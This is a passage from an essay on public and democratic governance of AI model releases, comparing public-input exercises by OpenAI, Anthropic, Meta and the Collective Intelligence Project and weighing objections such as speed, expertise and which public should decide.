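- Development: more people can help to build AI or adapt it to their needs.
- Profits: more people share the money that AI earns. A company could promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever exceeded 1% of the world's economic output.
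- Governance: the people whom AI affects have more influence over decisions about it, including who may use it.

Making an AI model more widely available can conflict with letting the public govern it. For example, an AI tool that designs new drugs would mainly benefit pharmaceutical researchers, but other people could use it to find poisons for chemical weapons. If most people would rather keep the tool in licensed laboratories, a company that published it would widen its use but overrule the majority.

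Seger and colleagues give priority to governance. They argue that wider access has no value in itself and that whether it is desirable depends on the interests and values of the people it affects. This argument needs a limit, because a majority may want something unjust. If 90% of a country wanted to keep a medical chatbot from a religious minority, a vote would not make that fair. A public body that decided on releases would therefore need constitutional protections for minorities, which Seger and colleagues list among democratic methods.

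Letting many people use a model does not give the public control over its release, though supporters of open models sometimes treat the two as the same. Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI when it released Stable Diffusion, objected to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Stability AI let many people use and alter its image generator, but the company was also unelected, and it made the release decision on behalf of everyone who might appear in a forged picture.

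### User choice within public limits

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) proposed a way to combine individual and collective control. ChatGPT would have default behaviour that suited as many people as possible, and each user could change it "up to limits defined by society". OpenAI wanted the public to help set both the defaults and the limits. For example, a user could choose a blunt debating partner even if other people hated its opinions, but could not make ChatGPT help plan a fraud.

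This is a sensible way to divide control over behaviour, because users know their own tastes and the limits protect outsiders. The defaults also matter, because many people never change their settings.

But the proposal does not settle whether to release a model. A footnote limits it to the behaviour of AI systems, and users can adjust a model only after somebody has released it. Suppose the public decides that a chatbot must never explain how to make a nerve agent, and the newest model refuses 99.9% of such requests. If people make 10,000 a year, about ten will succeed. The public's rule does not settle whether a model that fails ten times a year is safe enough to release.

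The limits would also hold only for hosted models. For an open-weight model, the public could reliably set limits only on publication itself.

OpenAI accepted in principle that the public should have a say in release. Its *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), which announced a grant programme, said that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight". Yet the grants were for questions about how models should behave, such as whether a chatbot should give medical advice. OpenAI chose these questions because it could test the answers by comparing a model changed to follow them with an unchanged one.

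### Ranking the risks

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, which designs ways for the public to help govern technology, asked 1,000 Americans to complete a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in "making AI safe for the public". The sample matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) explains that participants saw two statements at a time and voted for the one they preferred, and could also add their own.

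Participants voted on 136 statements. The most popular one warned against relying on AI that people don't understand, and the second demanded sufficient regulation. A call to get rid of regulations came last. The organisers wrote 92 of the statements, but participants wrote all five of the most popular ones, so a company that allowed votes only on its own list would have missed what people cared about most.

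OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond. It met six of the participants and agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, but it named no product changes in its written response. The organisers had removed statements that they could not act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL". This was reasonable in a project meant to choose which risks to test for, but it meant that nobody could vote for the view that companies should release no models.

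### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic went further and trained a model on the public's answers. It used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

1. The researchers asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
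2. The organisers removed duplicate, irrelevant and unusable statements, which left 275.
3. Software divided the participants into two groups with similar opinions, based on their votes.
4. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. They kept statements that scored at least 0.723.
5. They combined similar statements, rewrote them as instructions and trained a model on them. For comparison, they trained a second model on Anthropic's own constitution.

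Multiplying the shares of each group that agree protects the smaller group. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other has 300. If everyone in the larger group agrees with a statement but only half of the smaller group does, 85% of participants support it. Its score is only 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so it fails. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, but a statement could pass only if at least 72.3% of each group agreed with it.

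However, the process leaves contested questions unanswered. The groups did not agree on a statement putting the common good ahead of individual rights or on one putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so the constitution did not settle which should prevail. A release decision cannot stay open in this way. When the groups disagree, the model is withheld if release requires broad agreement, and released if withholding it requires broad agreement. Whoever writes the rule for what needs broad agreement may have more influence than the participants.

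The public's model did about as well as the other model on language and mathematics tests and showed less social bias on all nine measures. Both were research models. Anthropic later reported adding one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

One participant did raise a question about release, proposing that "AI should be restricted from those with a criminal record". Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the same exercise, gives this as an example of a statement that the organisers removed. They had a reason, since a rule about who may use a chatbot doesn't belong in a list of instructions to it. But a company cannot learn whom the public would exclude from a process that collects only such instructions.

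### Grants and a revised rulebook

OpenAI's 2023 grants gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic methods on at least 500 people per team. OpenAI did not intend the results to bind it, at least at first. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one team developed guidelines for chatbots, including on vaccines, with over 72% support across Democrats, independents and Republicans. But many teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Some also found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI.

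OpenAI then formed a team to build public input into its models. The team had two members in January 2024 and was hiring, according to Malay Mail (2024).

By 2025 OpenAI was using public input to revise its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80% of the time. OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes and, after internal review, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

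These participants did affect a product, but OpenAI's staff chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the final decisions. The staff did not ask participants whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant. OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules, which users cannot override.

### Meta's community forums

Meta worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which surveys a representative group of people before and after they discuss a subject with one another and with experts. The last two forums in the table were about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user.

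| Date | Participants | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | What principles should guide how chatbots deal with users? |
| October 2024 | About 1,000 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa | How should agents personalise their services, and how should agents and users interact? |
| November 2025 | 503 people in India and the United States | How should people use agents, and where do users see the most value in them? |

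*Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024) reports that opinions on some of the 2023 questions shifted by as much as 20.5% during the discussions. Afterwards, a majority accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were dealing with a chatbot. Broxmeyer, a governance director at Meta, wrote that the findings could help the company plan future work, but she did not name any product that had changed.

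The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* notes that Meta promised to publish more about what it did with the results of the 2024 forum. Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash for the 2025 forum, according to its *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Involving several companies makes it harder for one of them to choose flattering questions, but all six have an interest in people using agents.

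None of these company exercises could have stopped a release. No company had promised to follow the participants' recommendations, and the main questions assumed that people would be using the product.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 exercise that asked 202 people across the United States and 52 in Colorado to consider proposals from Colorado's AI law, rather than a company's product. The law deals with systems that make predictions and decisions about people, so the exercise would not have given participants a say over the release of a chatbot either.

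### Objections to asking the public

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposed broader participation in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022). He argued that participation takes a lot of resources, overlaps with what governments already do, and can create its own moral problems. He favored making existing public institutions more democratic instead.

His point about overlap is strong. A legislature that voters can dismiss has a better claim to speak for the public than a panel that Meta convened, and OpenAI itself described its grants as a complement to regulation. But a panel can also advise a legislature. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chair recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament then called a referendum, and voters approved the change in 2018. An assembly on AI could advise Congress on what a release law should require.

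It is less clear whom people would trust to make the decision. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* summarises surveys in which 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. That may reflect a low opinion of politicians or a high opinion of AI, and it does not show that people want companies to control releases. The 2023 ranking does not settle the question either, because people who all want "sufficient regulations" may still disagree about whether Congress, an agency or a citizens' assembly should write them.

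Another objection is that most people know too little. Anthropic admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and talked about it with friends or family, because in pilot tests others had submitted confused or off-topic statements. Even regular users make mistakes. At the meeting with OpenAI in 2023, one man learned that he could not teach a chatbot new traits just by talking to it.

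But a single conversation corrected that misunderstanding, and participants in an assembly don't have to do the experts' work. Experts can estimate that a release has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, but they have no special authority on whether getting better medicines a year earlier is worth that risk. Involving the public is harder when the evidence is too dangerous to show to hundreds of people, such as a method for getting past a model's safeguards. An assembly would then have to rely on a summary, preferably from someone who does not work for the developer.

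Public deliberation is also slow. The 2023 risk ranking took two weeks, but the report came out four months after the vote. In 2026 Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 in about two months. If every model needed its own assembly, many models would be out of date before their assemblies reported.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* argues that companies are deploying agents while people debate, so somebody is making these decisions anyway. Citizens could save time by setting standards before a model exists, such as how much evidence of safety a developer needs before publishing weights. They would have to revisit those standards as models and opinions changed. In one OpenAI-funded project, an average of 85% of participants supported a clause requiring regular updates.

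### Which public should decide?

When Anthropic consulted the public, it chose American adults as a manageable first step and acknowledged that they did not represent the world. This limitation is fairly easy to fix when the question is how a chatbot should behave, because a developer can repeat the exercise in other countries and adjust the chatbot for each one. Participants in Meta's 2024 forum preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones.

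Release decisions can be hard to divide by country because a release in one country can affect people in others. Suppose releasing a model would bring Americans $100 million in benefits and $40 million in expected harm, and everyone else $20 million in benefits and $110 million in expected harm. An American assembly that considered only Americans would approve the release, for a gain of $60 million. A world assembly would reject it, because the total harm of $150 million exceeds the total benefit of $120 million. The two assemblies could disagree even if both were well informed and fair to the people they represent.

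The same conflict arises when a country withholds a model from foreigners, as the US government did in June 2026, and people abroad lose a tool for their own defence.

Some philosophers argue that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. For a model that might help somebody start an epidemic, that would include nearly everyone on Earth. The Collective Intelligence Project recommends consulting the group of people most relevant to each question. A city could ask its residents about AI in local services, while an international body could consult people worldwide about a global agreement.

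Seger and colleagues suggest that a random sample could represent the world's population. Meta has consulted people on nearly that scale, with over 6,000 participants from 32 countries, though the subject was bullying in virtual reality rather than AI releases. Language is one obstacle. OpenAI's 2025 exercise was open only to people who could read English, and a team in the Philippines had trouble transcribing discussions because speech recognition worked poorly in local languages. In authoritarian countries, participants might also be afraid to disagree with their government.

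Random selection can miss the people a release would hurt most. A panel of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. A panel of 1,000 would include about ten on average, but the other 990 could easily outvote them. Anthropic's method of requiring agreement in both opinion groups might not help, because ten people are too few to form a separate one. The organisers could invite extra members of the affected group and require a written answer to their objections.

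A world panel would also lack power. If seats were allotted by population, Americans would hold about 4% of them, and neither the American nor the Chinese government would be likely to accept the panel's veto. The panel could still advise. American law could require officials to publish its objections and answer them before approving an open-weight release. Foreigners would not gain a vote, but officials would have to explain why they had accepted the $110 million of harm abroad.
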